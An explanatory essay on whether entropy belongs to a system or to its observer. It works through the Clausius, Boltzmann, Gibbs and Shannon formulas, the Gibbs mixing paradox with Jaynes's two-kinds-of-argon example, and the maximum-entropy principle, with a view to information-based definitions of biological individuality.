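# Is entropy a fact about a system or about its observer, and what follows for defining individuals?

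## What are entropy and individuality, and why are they connected?

Entropy is a quantity that physicists introduced in the nineteenth century to describe heat and work, including how much work a hot gas can yield. Engineers adopted it in the twentieth century to describe messages, including how far a message can be compressed. Most modern definitions calculate entropy from probabilities, and it is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over a thing's possible states. In biology, individuality is what makes something, such as a cell or a cat, a single unit distinct from its surroundings. Biologists disagree about which things are individuals, and *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes using entropy to help decide such cases. It defines an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into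 its own future.

An old dispute in physics affects that proposal. Some physicists hold that the probabilities used to calculate entropy express what an observer does not know about a system. If so, an individual defined by entropy may be an individual only for a particular observer. Two competent biologists might then watch the same ants, count different individuals, and both be right. Other physicists hold that entropy is a property of the system, much as mass is, in which case this problem may not arise.

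### Four formulas

The oldest formula has no probabilities in it. In 1865 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius, in *Concerning Several Conveniently Applicable Forms for the Main Equations*, considered a body that takes in small amounts of heat, dQ, at absolute temperature T. Suppose the body goes through a series of changes and comes back to its starting state, and suppose every step is reversible, so that an experimenter could run it backwards and leave no trace anywhere. The terms dQ/T then add up to zero. It follows that dQ/T is the change in some quantity that depends only on the body's present state and not on the route by which the body reached it. Clausius named this quantity entropy, after the Greek word for transformation:

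dS = dQ/T

When 600 joules of heat flow from a large body at 400 kelvin to a large body at 300 kelvin, the hot body loses 600/400 = 1.5 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 600/300 = 2, so the total rises by 0.5. An ideal engine running between the two bodies would have turned 150 of the 600 joules into work. The direct flow of heat loses that work, which equals the entropy increase times the colder temperature (0.5 × 300). Anyone with a thermometer and a way to measure heat can do this calculation without assuming that atoms exist.

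Ludwig Boltzmann, an Austrian physicist, brought the atoms in. His approach of 1877 uses two descriptions of the same gas. The microstate is the full physical configuration, with the position and momentum of every molecule. The macrostate is the set of all microstates that share the values of a few large-scale variables such as volume or pressure, which physicists call macrovariables. Every microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) explains, but a macrostate usually contains a huge number of microstates: swap two molecules and the pressure stays the same. The entropy of a macrostate is

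S = k log W

where W is the number of microstates in it and k, Boltzmann's constant, converts the result into joules per kelvin. (Positions and momenta vary continuously, so strictly W is a volume in the space of all possible microstates and not a count.) Boltzmann's tombstone carries this formula, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann’s Work in Statistical Physics* he never actually wrote it down.

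If a box holds 100 molecules and we record only which half each one is in, exactly one arrangement puts them all on the left, while about 10²⁹ put fifty on each side. By this crude count, the macrostate "all on the left" has an entropy of zero and the macrostate "evenly split" has an entropy of about 67k. The counts are the same for 100 coin tosses, with heads in place of left. In Boltzmann's picture, the entropy of a gas rises when a dividing wall is removed and the gas spreads through its container, because it moves from a macrostate with few microstates to one with vastly more.

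The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs (1902), in *Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics*, worked with something larger than one gas. He imagined an infinite number of copies of the system, as Brown and Mackey (2015) describe it, and called the collection an ensemble. The copies differ in their microstates, and a probability density p(x) gives the share of them at or near each microstate x. The entropy is then

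S = −k ∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

If p is uniform over a region of volume W, Gibbs's formula reduces to k log W, the same form as Boltzmann's, but the two can give different values for the same system. For example, suppose a box is divided in half by an imaginary line, and the one molecule inside has a three-quarters probability of being in the left half. Gibbs's formula gives an entropy 0.56k higher than if the molecule were certainly on the left. With even odds, the difference would be 0.69k. Boltzmann's formula, with "left" and "right" as the macrostates, gives the same value in all these cases, because the molecule is in fact in one half or the other and the halves are equally large.

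For large systems in thermal equilibrium, the Gibbs and Boltzmann entropies nearly agree. The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained why in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965). In a large system, the Gibbs entropy measures the logarithm of the volume that the reasonably probable microstates fill, and it makes almost no difference per particle whether "reasonably probable" means a region that holds 50 percent of the probability or 99 percent. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) also states that the two match to leading order in this case. Away from equilibrium they need not match. For instance, the laws of motion keep the Gibbs entropy of an isolated system constant, while the Boltzmann entropy can grow as the system moves from one macrostate to the next.

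The fourth formula comes from the theory of communication. In 1948 Claude Shannon wanted to measure how uncertain a receiver is about a message before it arrives. For a variable whose possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, he used

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

with the result in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none, since nobody learns anything from tossing it.

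Apart from the constant and the base of the logarithm, this is Gibbs's formula. *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy* (2024) traces the expression back to Boltzmann, who called it the H-function, and Gibbs, who called it the average of the index of probability. Neither called it entropy. A shared formula does not show that the quantities are the same. One can compute the Shannon entropy of the letters in a novel, for example, but the result is not a thermodynamic entropy. If the variable is the microstate of a gas, however, each bit corresponds to k log 2 of thermodynamic entropy, roughly 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* recounts how Jaynes built a programme on the claim that the two entropies follow from the same logic.

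### Conditional entropy and mutual information

Measures of individuality need one further step, from the entropy of a single variable to the relation between two. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin, S, behind a screen and calls out a result, R, which is correct nine times in ten whichever way the coin falls. Before the toss a listener is 1 bit uncertain about what the caller will say. A second listener who can see the coin is less uncertain, because she only has to wonder whether the caller will make a mistake. That remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy, written H(R|S), and here it is 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference:

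I(S;R) = H(R) − H(R|S) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the entropy of the other. It is symmetric, so a coin toss and the call provide the same amount of information about each other.

If the same caller calls the biased coin instead of the fair one, the caller says "heads" 82 percent of the time, H(R) drops to 0.68 bits, and the mutual information drops to 0.21 bits. With a two-headed coin, the mutual information is zero. The caller is equally reliable in all three cases, so mutual information depends both on how one variable leads to the other and on how probable the first variable's values were to begin with. The dependence on those starting probabilities matters much more than it does for a coin when the first variable is the present state of an organism and someone has to say how probable each state is.

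If a listener already knows a third variable E, the conditional mutual information I(S;R|E) measures how much further learning S reduces their uncertainty about R. Biologists can use it to measure how much information a system's own state adds once they know the state of its environment.

### Three readings

Brown and Mackey call it curious and disturbing that Gibbs's method describes an ensemble of systems, while experimenters only ever measure a single system. If the laboratory contains only one gas, it is unclear what the probabilities describe.

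On the epistemic reading, probabilities express what an observer with given information should expect. *Honesty in Inference*, American Scientist's review of Jaynes's book on probability, describes his position as the view that a probability measures a state of knowledge and changes when the knowledge does. For example, someone who knows only that a coin is biased nine to one has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next toss, which falls to zero once they see it land.

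The frequentist reading takes probabilities to be relative frequencies, in repeated trials or over a long time. The 0.47 bits then describe a long series of tosses, whether or not anyone is watching, rather than the next toss in particular. In *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008), the philosopher Roman Frigg groups frequencies and time averages as "ontic" probabilities, meaning they belong to the world, and treats the epistemic approach separately.

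Defenders of the physical reading say that entropy belongs to the system, whatever anyone knows about it. They usually start from Boltzmann's count of microstates. A gas is in one microstate at any moment, and therefore in one macrostate, so Frigg observes that we can also regard the macrostate's entropy as a property of the gas.

### Three ways to depend on an observer

The claim that entropy depends on the observer can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

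Saying that entropy depends on the observer can mean that it depends on the information the observer has. Entropy then changes when the observer learns something, even if the system and the variables used to describe it stay the same. The listener who looks behind the screen is the simplest example. For a gas, Jaynes wrote that W measures our "degree of ignorance" about the true microstate when we know only the usual macrovariables, a remark he credited to Boltzmann.

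It can also mean that entropy depends on the variables the observer chooses. Jaynes's example is a crystal of Rochelle salt, which a physicist might describe by temperature, pressure and volume in one set of experiments and by temperature, strain and electric polarisation in another. Each description has its own entropy function, and Jaynes thought it meaningless to ask for *the* entropy of the crystal until somebody has named the variables. Grad (1961) similarly blamed much of the confusion in the subject on the belief that there is only one entropy. He thought the right choice depends on the phenomena, the precision available and the investigator's interests. But two physicists who choose the same variables and the same way of measuring volume in the space of microstates will get the same W, whatever else either of them knows. Entropy in this sense is no more a matter of opinion than the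 speed of a car, which depends on the frame of reference.

Finally, it can mean that entropy depends on what the observer can control. An experimenter who can set only the temperature and volume of a gas cannot choose its microstate, so each time she repeats the experiment, the gas starts somewhere else in the region that those settings allow. Jaynes regarded the size of that region, as a measure of her control over the microstate, as the "objective" side of W, and her ignorance as the "subjective" side.

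Information and control often grow together, as they do in the argon thought experiment that Jaynes (1992) used in *The Gibbs Paradox* to argue that entropy depends on the observer. But an observer can also have detailed information and little control. For example, an engineer who knows the position of every molecule in a gas but has only a piston to push can control only the gas's volume.

All three kinds of dependence have counterparts in biology. Two ecologists with different field records may assign different probabilities to the present state of an ant colony. They may also measure different things, with one counting foragers every hour and the other weighing the nest every spring. Finally, one may be able to remove the queen, while the other can only observe the colony.

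### Why biologists turned to entropy

Biologists usually identify an individual by a boundary, such as a membrane, and the ability to replicate, but both criteria have problem cases. Most worker ants in many species never reproduce, yet their colony persists and adapts, even though its members are physically separate animals. A virus replicates only by means of the cell it infects. Krakauer and colleagues cite figures of about 37 trillion microbes and some 30 trillion human cells in a human body, and until recently biologists did not count the microbes as part of the person. They suspected that a membrane is one way for an individual to hold together, not what defines it. They wanted a procedure that visitors to an unfamiliar planet could use while knowing almost nothing about its life, so they went back to Boltzmann's microstates and Shannon's channel. In Shannon's scheme, a sender passes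 a signal to a receiver and noise corrupts some of it. The sender and receiver can be a parent and its offspring, with mutation as part of the noise, or the same organism now and a moment later. If nearly all the information that could get through does, Krakauer and colleagues take that as evidence of an individual, and they use mutual information to build several measures of individuality.

They knew that an ant colony might be an individual in name only, because humans habitually see certain clusters as things. Their measures were meant to help find out whether colonies and viruses are individuals "in a deeper physical sense". But calculating mutual information requires probabilities and a choice of variables, and a physicist like Jaynes would ask whose probabilities and whose choice they are.

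## Why did Jaynes conclude from the Gibbs paradox that entropy depends on the observer?

Entropy rises when two different gases mix, but not when two samples of the same gas do. In the 1870s Gibbs noticed that the size of the rise does not depend on how different the gases are, and physicists have argued ever since about what this implies. Jaynes concluded that entropy is a property of an experimenter's description of a gas, not of the gas itself. He had a strong case that entropy depends on which variables the experimenter uses and controls, but a much weaker one that it depends on what she believes.

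### The entropy of mixing

Suppose a wall divides a box of volume V. The left side, of volume V₁, holds n₁ moles of one ideal gas, and the right side holds n₂ moles of another at the same temperature and pressure. The left side therefore contains a fraction f = V₁/V of the molecules. If someone removes the wall, each gas spreads through the whole box, while the temperature, pressure and total energy stay the same.

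Clausius's dQ/T gives the change in entropy only along a reversible route, so we need a reversible way to get from the separate gases to the mixture. Corti (2012), in *Comment on “The Gibbs paradox and the distinguishability of identical particles”*, replaces the wall with two movable membranes. One of them blocks the left-hand gas and lets the right-hand gas through. The left-hand gas slowly pushes this membrane across the box, expanding from V₁ to V, and does work n₁RT log(V/V₁), where R is the gas constant and the logarithm is natural. An ideal gas at constant temperature has constant energy, so it must absorb the same amount of heat from its surroundings. Dividing that heat by T gives an entropy increase of n₁R log(V/V₁), or −n₁R log f. The other membrane does the same for the other gas. With n moles in total, the sum is

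ΔS = −nR[f log f + (1−f) log(1−f)]

For one mole of each gas, the entropy increase is 2R log 2, or 11.5 joules per kelvin. Removing the wall produces no work, but at 300 kelvin the two membranes would produce T × ΔS, about 3.5 kilojoules, which is enough to lift an adult five metres.

Apart from the constant, the formula is Shannon's. It measures how uncertain we would be about which gas a molecule belongs to if we drew one at random from the mixture. With equal amounts of two gases, the uncertainty is 1 bit per molecule.

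The formula contains no property of either gas. Mixing a mole of helium with a mole of xenon raises the entropy by 11.5 joules per kelvin, and so does mixing a mole each of two gases that differ by one barely measurable property. But if the two moles are of the same gas, the increase is zero. Gibbs saw no limit to how similar two gases could be and still produce the full increase. He even imagined two gases that behave identically in the box and differ only in some other environment. Every atom could then follow the same path as in the mixing of a single gas, yet the entropy would rise only when the gases were different.

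### What it means to restore a gas

According to Jaynes, Gibbs had solved the puzzle by 1874, but explained the solution in a sentence so obscure that readers missed it for a century. The solution depends on what an experimenter has to do to undo the mixing.

To undo the mixing of oxygen with nitrogen, she has to return every oxygen molecule to the oxygen side, though not to its exact original position. This requires a change elsewhere, such as a weight falling or heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one. After mixing oxygen with oxygen, she only has to slide the wall back in. Each half then has the same temperature, pressure, volume and amount of gas as before, so she has restored the thermodynamic state without needing such a change, even though about half the molecules are now on the other side from where they started. She couldn't return those molecules to their original sides unless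 someone had followed each one's entire path, because an oxygen molecule has no property that shows which side it came from.

"Restoring" the gas therefore means one thing for unlike gases and another for identical ones, and Jaynes explained the jump from 11.5 to zero by this change of meaning. As two gases become more alike, a membrane that separates them gets harder to find, but such a membrane still yields the full 3.5 kilojoules until the gases are identical and there is nothing to separate.

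Jaynes concluded from this that any system's entropy depends on the macrovariables an experimenter uses to define its state. Experimenters seldom use more than four, and two who use different ones will place the same microstate in different macrostates. They can therefore correctly assign different entropies to the same gas, even though the position and velocity of every atom are the same for both of them.

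### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes worried that saying entropy depends on the observer might sound like a philosophical interpretation with no physical consequences, so he invented an example in which the choice of entropy affects how much work a chemist can get.

Suppose argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in an element called Whifnium and A1 does not. Whifnium is so rare that nobody has discovered it, so a twentieth-century chemist cannot tell the two kinds apart or prepare them separately. She assigns zero entropy change to the mixing of two samples of argon, and every measurement she can make is consistent with this. Then, by chance, she fills the left half of a box with pure A1 and the right half with pure A2. She removes the wall between them, sees nothing happen, and again assigns zero entropy change.

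A century later, chemists have Whifnium and can deliberately fill one half with A1 and the other with A2. When they remove the wall, every atom might follow the same path as in the lucky experiment, but the chemists assign the mixing an entropy increase of 11.5 joules per kelvin.

They can also get work from the mixing. They place a Whifnium piston next to the wall and remove the wall. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides. A1 cannot pass, so it pushes the piston slowly across the box and delivers 1.7 kilojoules, which is T times A1's share of the entropy of mixing. A2 spreads out without doing work, so the work it could have done is lost. When chemists later discover Whafnium, which lets A1 through and blocks A2, they build a second piston from it and collect the full 3.5 kilojoules.

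Jaynes wrote that the chemists' greater knowledge corresponds exactly to their greater control, because the position of the piston is a new variable that they can set. He added that they need not use it. A laboratory that doesn't use the pistons can still assign zero entropy to the mixing of argon and correctly predict everything it measures with the old equipment. He considered the story only slightly fanciful, because something close to it had happened when isotopes were discovered, which left textbook writers confused about whether to include the entropy of mixing isotopes.

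### The trickster

The same apparatus can make a competent chemist think she is watching a violation of the second law of thermodynamics, which in its traditional form says that the total entropy of an isolated system cannot fall. Jaynes imagined showing two experiments to two observers, only one of whom knows that there are two kinds of argon.

In the first experiment, A1 and A2 mix without any pistons. The surroundings do not change, and as far as the ignorant observer can tell, neither does the argon. In the second, someone mixes the gases using both pistons. The argon again ends at its original temperature, pressure and volume, but the gas has done 3.5 kilojoules of work and the surrounding heat bath has lost the same amount of heat. The ignorant observer thinks the argon is back in its original state. To her, heat has turned entirely into work with no other change, and the total entropy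 has fallen by 11.5 joules per kelvin. The informed observer sees nothing strange, because the argon's entropy rose by as much as the bath's fell.

A third observer might know that A2 is itself a mixture of two kinds, and could fool the informed observer in the same way. Jaynes believed that a physical system always has more macroscopic variables than anyone is observing or controlling, so someone else could always use one of them to fool the observer. He therefore restated the second law: nobody can reproducibly decrease entropy by manipulating the macroscopic variables chosen to define the state. The law does not rule out a decrease if someone manipulates a variable outside that set. A physicist who seems to see a violation should look for a variable she has overlooked before reporting it.

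However, the trickster can do this only once per box, because the experiment leaves A1 and A2 mixed, and separating them would take at least the 3.5 kilojoules he gained. If the ignorant observer asked him to repeat the trick with the same argon, he would fail, and she would learn that the argon had not returned to its original state.

### Variables, control and belief

In the argon story, the later chemists know more than the earlier one, describe argon with an extra variable, and can do more with it. To find out which of these differences affects the entropy, we have to vary them separately.

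In the Rochelle salt example, which Jaynes had published in 1965, only the choice of variables changes. A physicist who switches from one set to the other must also switch entropy functions, even if she has learned nothing new about the crystal. Jaynes anticipated the reply that there must be a "true" entropy that depends on all the crystal's degrees of freedom. The endless series of tricksters in his later paper suggests his answer, that no experimenter ever finishes listing them. That doesn't prove the list is endless, but it means the entropies physicists actually measure come from incomplete lists.

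Knowledge can be separated from control in the case of argon, because the work a chemist gets depends on the gases and the equipment, not on the chemist's beliefs. Suppose a chemist has read that one of her bottles contains A1 and the other A2, but she has no special piston or other means of separating them. She gets no work when she mixes the gases. A second chemist believes that all argon is the same, but he has built a piston out of Whifnium, mistaking it for steel. When he removes the wall, the piston moves and he gets 1.7 kilojoules of work that he did not expect. A third is wrongly convinced that pure A1 is a mixture of two kinds. She predicts 3.5 kilojoules and gets nothing, whatever pistons she uses.

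Jaynes sometimes claimed more than this. He wrote that the work we can extract depends "obviously and necessarily" on our subjective information about the microstate. He compared this to fishing, where the number of fish you catch is an objective fact but depends on what you know about fish. He was right in the sense that knowledge helps people build the right piston and put it in the right place. But a chemist's knowledge of argon affects the work only through what she does with her apparatus, just as an angler's knowledge affects her catch only through what she does with her rod.

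The distinction answers a worry of James Clerk Maxwell's, which Bais and Farmer recount in *The Physics of Information* (2007). Maxwell imagined two gases that physicists first took to be the same and later found to be different, and he concluded with some discomfort that entropy would depend on the experimenter's state of mind. Bais and Farmer reply that entropy reflects the constraints on a system, including which measurements are possible or admissible. They attribute this to our choices rather than our lack of knowledge. *Work and entropy of mixing in isolated quantum systems* (2025) likewise traces the Gibbs paradox to observers' differing abilities to distinguish the gases.

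### Does quantum mechanics settle the matter?

Many textbooks give a different explanation that doesn't involve observers. It concerns a second problem, also called the Gibbs paradox.

Suppose that each half of the box has volume V and contains N molecules of the same gas. In classical physics, each molecule can be anywhere in its half, so the number of microstates for each half is proportional to V^N. Boltzmann's formula then gives the two halves a total entropy of 2Nk log(V), leaving aside the part that depends on temperature. Without the wall, 2N molecules share a volume of 2V, and the entropy is 2Nk log(2V). The difference is 2Nk log(2), which is again 11.5 joules per kelvin for a mole on each side. The classical count therefore gives an entropy of mixing even when the gases are identical, although nobody has ever extracted work from mixing a gas with itself.

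Dividing the number of microstates by N!, the number of ways to rearrange N molecules, corrects the count. *Statistical mechanics from quantum envariance and exchange symmetry* (2025) gives the usual justification. Quantum particles of the same type are indistinguishable, so swapping two of them does not produce a new state, and the classical method counted each state too many times.

In 1965 Jaynes mentioned in passing that quantum statistics was well known to resolve the paradox. By 1992 Jaynes had come to regard this as an error that he had taught for most of his career. He took his reason from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli. Clausius defined entropy by adding heat to a closed body, so the number of molecules never changes along the route, and the definition cannot settle how entropy depends on that number. For a simple gas, it allows any entropy of the form

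S = k[N log V + (3/2)N log T + g(N)]

where g can be any function at all. Physicists usually want entropy to be extensive, meaning that twice as much gas at the same temperature and pressure has twice the entropy. Pauli saw that this is a separate condition which they have to impose, and that it forces g(N) to equal −N log N plus a constant times N. For large N, this is the same correction as dividing by N!, apart from terms proportional to N that cancel when the gases mix. The unwanted 11.5 joules per kelvin disappears without any quantum mechanics. Jaynes also pointed out that extensivity is only an approximation. Surface effects produce small departures from it, and it fails for systems with long-range forces such as gravity.

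A defender of the quantum explanation can reply that the N! is more than a convention, because physicists who leave it out get wrong results when molecules move between liquid and vapour or take part in chemical reactions. Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, agree that such experiments require the N!, but justify it without quantum mechanics. They group together all the microstates that differ only in which molecule is which, and call each group a mesostate. Identifying the exact microstate takes log N! more information than identifying the mesostate. Tseng and Caticha regard the entropy of the microstates and the entropy of the mesostates as correct measures of different things. When molecules evaporate, an experimenter cares how many have left the liquid and not which ones, so she should compare her measurements with the entropy of the mesostates.

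They use milk as an example. No two droplets of fat are exactly alike under an electron microscope, so the indistinguishability of quantum particles does not apply to them. A physicist can still describe the thermodynamics of milk perfectly well by treating the droplets as interchangeable. Corti gives the example of the entropy tables that engineers use to analyse turbines, which do not account for steam being a mixture of ordinary and heavy water.

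If a better experiment reveals two kinds of particle, the experimenter has to regroup the microstates, because swapping particles of different kinds now makes a difference. The new entropy does not approach the old one as the two kinds become more alike, since the two groupings remain different. Tseng and Caticha conclude that a system has many entropies, each relating two descriptions of it: the macrovariables someone has fixed and the finer states those variables leave open. N. G. van Kampen and Grad reached similar views of the paradox without relying on information theory, and van Kampen strongly opposed its use in statistical mechanics. One can therefore accept that entropy depends on the choice of variables without accepting the epistemic reading of probability.

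Jaynes underplayed one contribution of quantum mechanics. If two atoms are exactly alike in every property, no Whifnium will ever separate them by their properties. The series of tricksters would then end, at least for the mixing of gases.

Another response is to deny that there is a jump. *Resolving the Gibbs Paradox through Local Free Space and Collision Potential* (2026) proposes an entropy of mixing that changes continuously with the properties of the molecules and reaches zero for identical gases. But in the standard calculation, an ideal membrane yields 3.5 kilojoules however slight the difference between the gases, so if the change is gradual, this calculation must fail for nearly identical gases. Measurements cannot easily decide the question because, as the paper acknowledges, the entropy due to mixing alone remains hard to measure directly.

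### Was the ignorant chemist simply wrong?

The mathematician Arnold Neumaier, in *Entropy and knowledge*, objects that Jaynes mistook a bad model for a different point of view. An engineer calculates the entropy of a glass of water from its temperature, pressure and volume, and the formula doesn't include anyone's knowledge. A physicist who ignores friction when calculating the energy of a pendulum will get the wrong energy, but no one would conclude from this that energy depends on the observer. On this view, the twentieth-century chemist has the wrong model of argon, so her answer of zero is a mistake.

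*Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* (2008), a book that Neumaier wrote with Dennis Westra, gives a real example. Chemists first treated hydrogen as a single substance, but thermodynamic measurements forced them to distinguish two forms, ortho- and parahydrogen, which differ in how their two nuclear spins are aligned. The chemists replaced the old model rather than keeping both entropies as equally good perspectives on the same measurements.

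The comparison with the pendulum is less convincing for the chemist who worked before anyone had Whifnium. A physicist who ignores friction can watch the pendulum slow down, but the chemist's value of zero agrees with every experiment that anyone could then perform. Neumaier states that two adequate models will always have the same entropy, but the book allows that a coarse model and a detailed one may both fit all the available data and still disagree about some thermodynamic quantities. It also allows that the entropy of mixing is unobservable if no known process affects the two kinds differently. Its description of the true value of the entropy as "relative only to the algebra of quantities chosen to model the system" is very close to what Jaynes said about Rochelle salt.

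Neumaier's argument is stronger once the trickster uses his pistons. The ignorant observer's entropy function predicts no work, but the pistons extract 3.5 kilojoules, so her figure of zero is not a second valid account of that experiment. Jaynes would not disagree, since his restated law does not apply when someone manipulates a variable she has left out, and he advises her to find that variable.

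Jaynes and *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* therefore disagree less about gases than about how to describe the choice of variables. Jaynes emphasised that experimenters are free to choose. *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* calls finding the right variables "a matter of discovery, not of subjective choice", because the accuracy one wants determines which variables one needs. Both can be right, because a chemist can choose which experiments to predict and how precisely, but she can't then choose how many variables that requires. If two observers assign different entropies to the same gas, either they are concerned with different experiments or at least one of them is wrong.

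### Not knowing which molecule is where

In *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle*, Zhang (2026) argues more directly that knowledge matters. Zhang counts states classically, without dividing by N!, and attributes the paradox to the usual practice of adding the entropies of the two halves.

Suppose again that there are N molecules of the same gas on each side of the wall. We do not know which of the 2N molecules are on the left. With two molecules on each side there are six possibilities, and with a mole on each side the logarithm of the number of possibilities is close to 2N log 2. Zhang counts this as part of our ignorance, so it adds 2Nk log 2 to the entropy before the wall is removed. Removing the wall lets each molecule move through the whole box, which increases our uncertainty about its position and motion but ends our uncertainty about which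 half it is confined to. The two changes cancel, so the entropy stays the same. If the gases are different, we know from the start that all the A molecules are on the left and all the B molecules are on the right, so there is no extra term to cancel the increase, and the entropy rises by 2Nk log 2.

Oddly, this means that two sealed boxes of argon in different cities would have a joint entropy greater than the sum of their separate entropies, because nobody knows which atoms are in which city. Zhang accepts that entropies are not additive in general, and argues that this follows from Shannon's rule for combining uncertainties. The method gives the same entropy changes as the usual one when gases mix, so a mixing experiment cannot show which is right.

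The calculation counts the arrangements that are compatible with the wall and with the amount of gas on each side. The number is the same whether we describe these as the arrangements that the chemist cannot rule out, as Zhang does, or as the ones she cannot choose between with her equipment. So the calculation doesn't show that ignorance is what matters, either.

But Zhang also argues that if someone knew which side every molecule of a single gas had come from, a special membrane could let through only the molecules from one side, and the mixing would yield work. Corti considers a similar membrane and concludes that thermodynamics never required identical gases to have zero entropy of mixing. In his view, the value is zero because nobody can currently track the molecules. Knowledge does seem to make the difference here, since the gas is the same whether or not anyone can track its molecules.

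But unlike a Whifnium piston, this membrane would need information about individual molecules. Whifnium responds to a property that all A2 atoms share. The molecules that started on the left of a box of oxygen share no such property, so the membrane would need a list of about 10²⁴ molecules and some way of checking each arriving molecule against it. Corti notes that collecting this information increases entropy elsewhere, and treats that increase as separate from the entropy of mixing.

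Bais and Farmer explain that erasing the information takes work even if collecting it takes none. According to a principle of the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit takes at least kT log 2 of work, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. The chemist's list has one bit for each molecule, left or right, so erasing it to use the membrane again would take at least 3.5 kilojoules, as much work as the membrane could have yielded. The list is a physical record, and it is useful only if it is correct. If it were random, the membrane would let through the wrong molecules as often as the right ones and yield no work, however confident the chemist was in it.

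## Does the maximum-entropy principle give every observer the same probabilities?

Two chemists who describe a gas with the same variables can still disagree about how probable each microstate is, and Gibbs's and Shannon's entropy formulas depend on those probabilities. If each chemist could choose them freely, entropy would be partly a matter of personal opinion. To prevent this, Jaynes proposed that anyone assigning probabilities should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what they know. Two people with the same information then arrive at the same probabilities, but only if "the same information" includes the same list of possibilities and the same way of turning evidence into a constraint.

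### Epistemic but not personal

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, called a probability that does not come from frequencies both "subjective" and "objective". It is subjective because it describes a state of knowledge, which no experiment on the system can measure. It should be objective because it should not depend on the personality of whoever assigns it. Jaynes therefore required that we assign the same prior probabilities in two problems if we have the same prior information in both, and he thought nobody could quarrel with this requirement.

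The statistician Leonard Savage disagreed, holding that two reasonable people could have the same evidence and different probabilities. Jaynes replied that probabilities of that kind belong to psychology. He would listen to an engineer's opinion about whether a machine will fail, but only because she has calculated the stresses and the rate of wear. He wanted the analysis to use those facts directly. Frigg calls Jaynes's position "impersonalism" and considers the usual label, subjectivism, a misnomer.

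The rule can use only what Jaynes called testable information, meaning that we can check whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "The quantity is less than 6" is testable, and so is a statement about the quantity's average. "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that it might be greater than 100" is not testable, even if we respect Jones's judgment.

An observer following the principle chooses the distribution with the highest entropy because any other would favour some possibilities without evidence. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, describes this distribution as maximally non-committal about whatever the evidence leaves open.

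### A die with an average of 4.5

Jaynes invented a problem about a die to illustrate the method, and a Predictive Science Lab course notebook uses the same problem and recomputes his answer. Someone throws a die many times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5. What probability should we give each face on the next throw?

Many distributions have an average of 4.5. The die might always land on 4 or 5, with equal probability, or it might never land on 1 or 2 and show the other four faces equally often. To find the one with the highest entropy, we maximise −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ while keeping Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ i pᵢ = 4.5. Lagrange's method adds each constraint to the entropy with an unknown multiplier:

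L = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ i pᵢ − 4.5)

At the maximum, a small change in any pᵢ leaves L unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each pᵢ must be zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 + α + λi = 0

Therefore pᵢ is proportional to e^(λi). Since the probabilities must add up to 1,

pᵢ = e^(λi) / Z, where Z = e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^(6λ)

The average of 4.5 fixes the remaining unknown, λ, at 0.371. Each face is then 1.45 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer. The probabilities for one to six spots are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347, the same values Jaynes gave. The distribution has an entropy of 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die.

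If we replace the number of spots with the energy of a microstate and fix the average energy, the same derivation gives the distribution that Gibbs used for a body in contact with a heat bath. In this distribution, the probability of a microstate falls exponentially with its energy. Gibbs had found it by essentially the same maximisation, but did not clearly explain why anyone should maximise entropy. Jaynes thought Shannon's work supplied the explanation.

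Frigg asks why a single measurement of a gas should match the expected value, when no throw of a fair die ever shows the expected 3.5 spots. Jaynes's answer was that the maximum-entropy principle gives reliable predictions only for quantities whose distribution has a sharp peak. A gas has so many microstates that the peaks for the usual macrovariables typically have a relative width of about 10⁻¹², so almost any measurement will be very close to the average. The distribution for a single throw of a die has no such peak, so the principle cannot reliably predict the result.

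### Counting sequences

Jaynes also had an argument from frequencies. Suppose someone throws the die M times, and consider every possible sequence of results whose average is 4.5. The number of sequences in which one spot comes up m₁ times, two spots m₂ times and so on is

W = M! / (m₁! m₂! … m₆!)

For large M, log W divided by M approaches the entropy of the frequencies, so the frequencies that can arise in the most ways are numerically the same as the maximum-entropy probabilities. W also becomes very sharply peaked around these frequencies. In 1,000 throws with an average of 4.5, frequencies close to Jaynes's six values can arise in more than 10⁹⁰ times as many ways as 250 each of threes, fours, fives and sixes.

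We can predict how a real die will behave by counting sequences only if the sequences that fit the constraint are about equally likely, and a particular die may be loaded in a way that favours some of them. Jaynes accepted this. He imagined two observers of the same experiment: Mr. A knows the averages of two quantities, and Mr. B knows those two and a third. If the third average is what Mr. A would have predicted, both men have the same distribution. Otherwise, Mr. B's distribution has lower entropy, and Mr. A is wrong about the third quantity. Mr. B may also be wrong about something if the experiment involves a fourth constraint that neither man knows about.

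If a maximum-entropy prediction keeps failing, that is evidence of a missing constraint. Jaynes believed this had happened around 1900, when Gibbs's method, applied to classical mechanics, gave the wrong heat capacities. Real bodies consistently had less entropy than the method predicted. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, and finding it led to quantum theory. Jaynes therefore thought the principle was most useful when its predictions failed.

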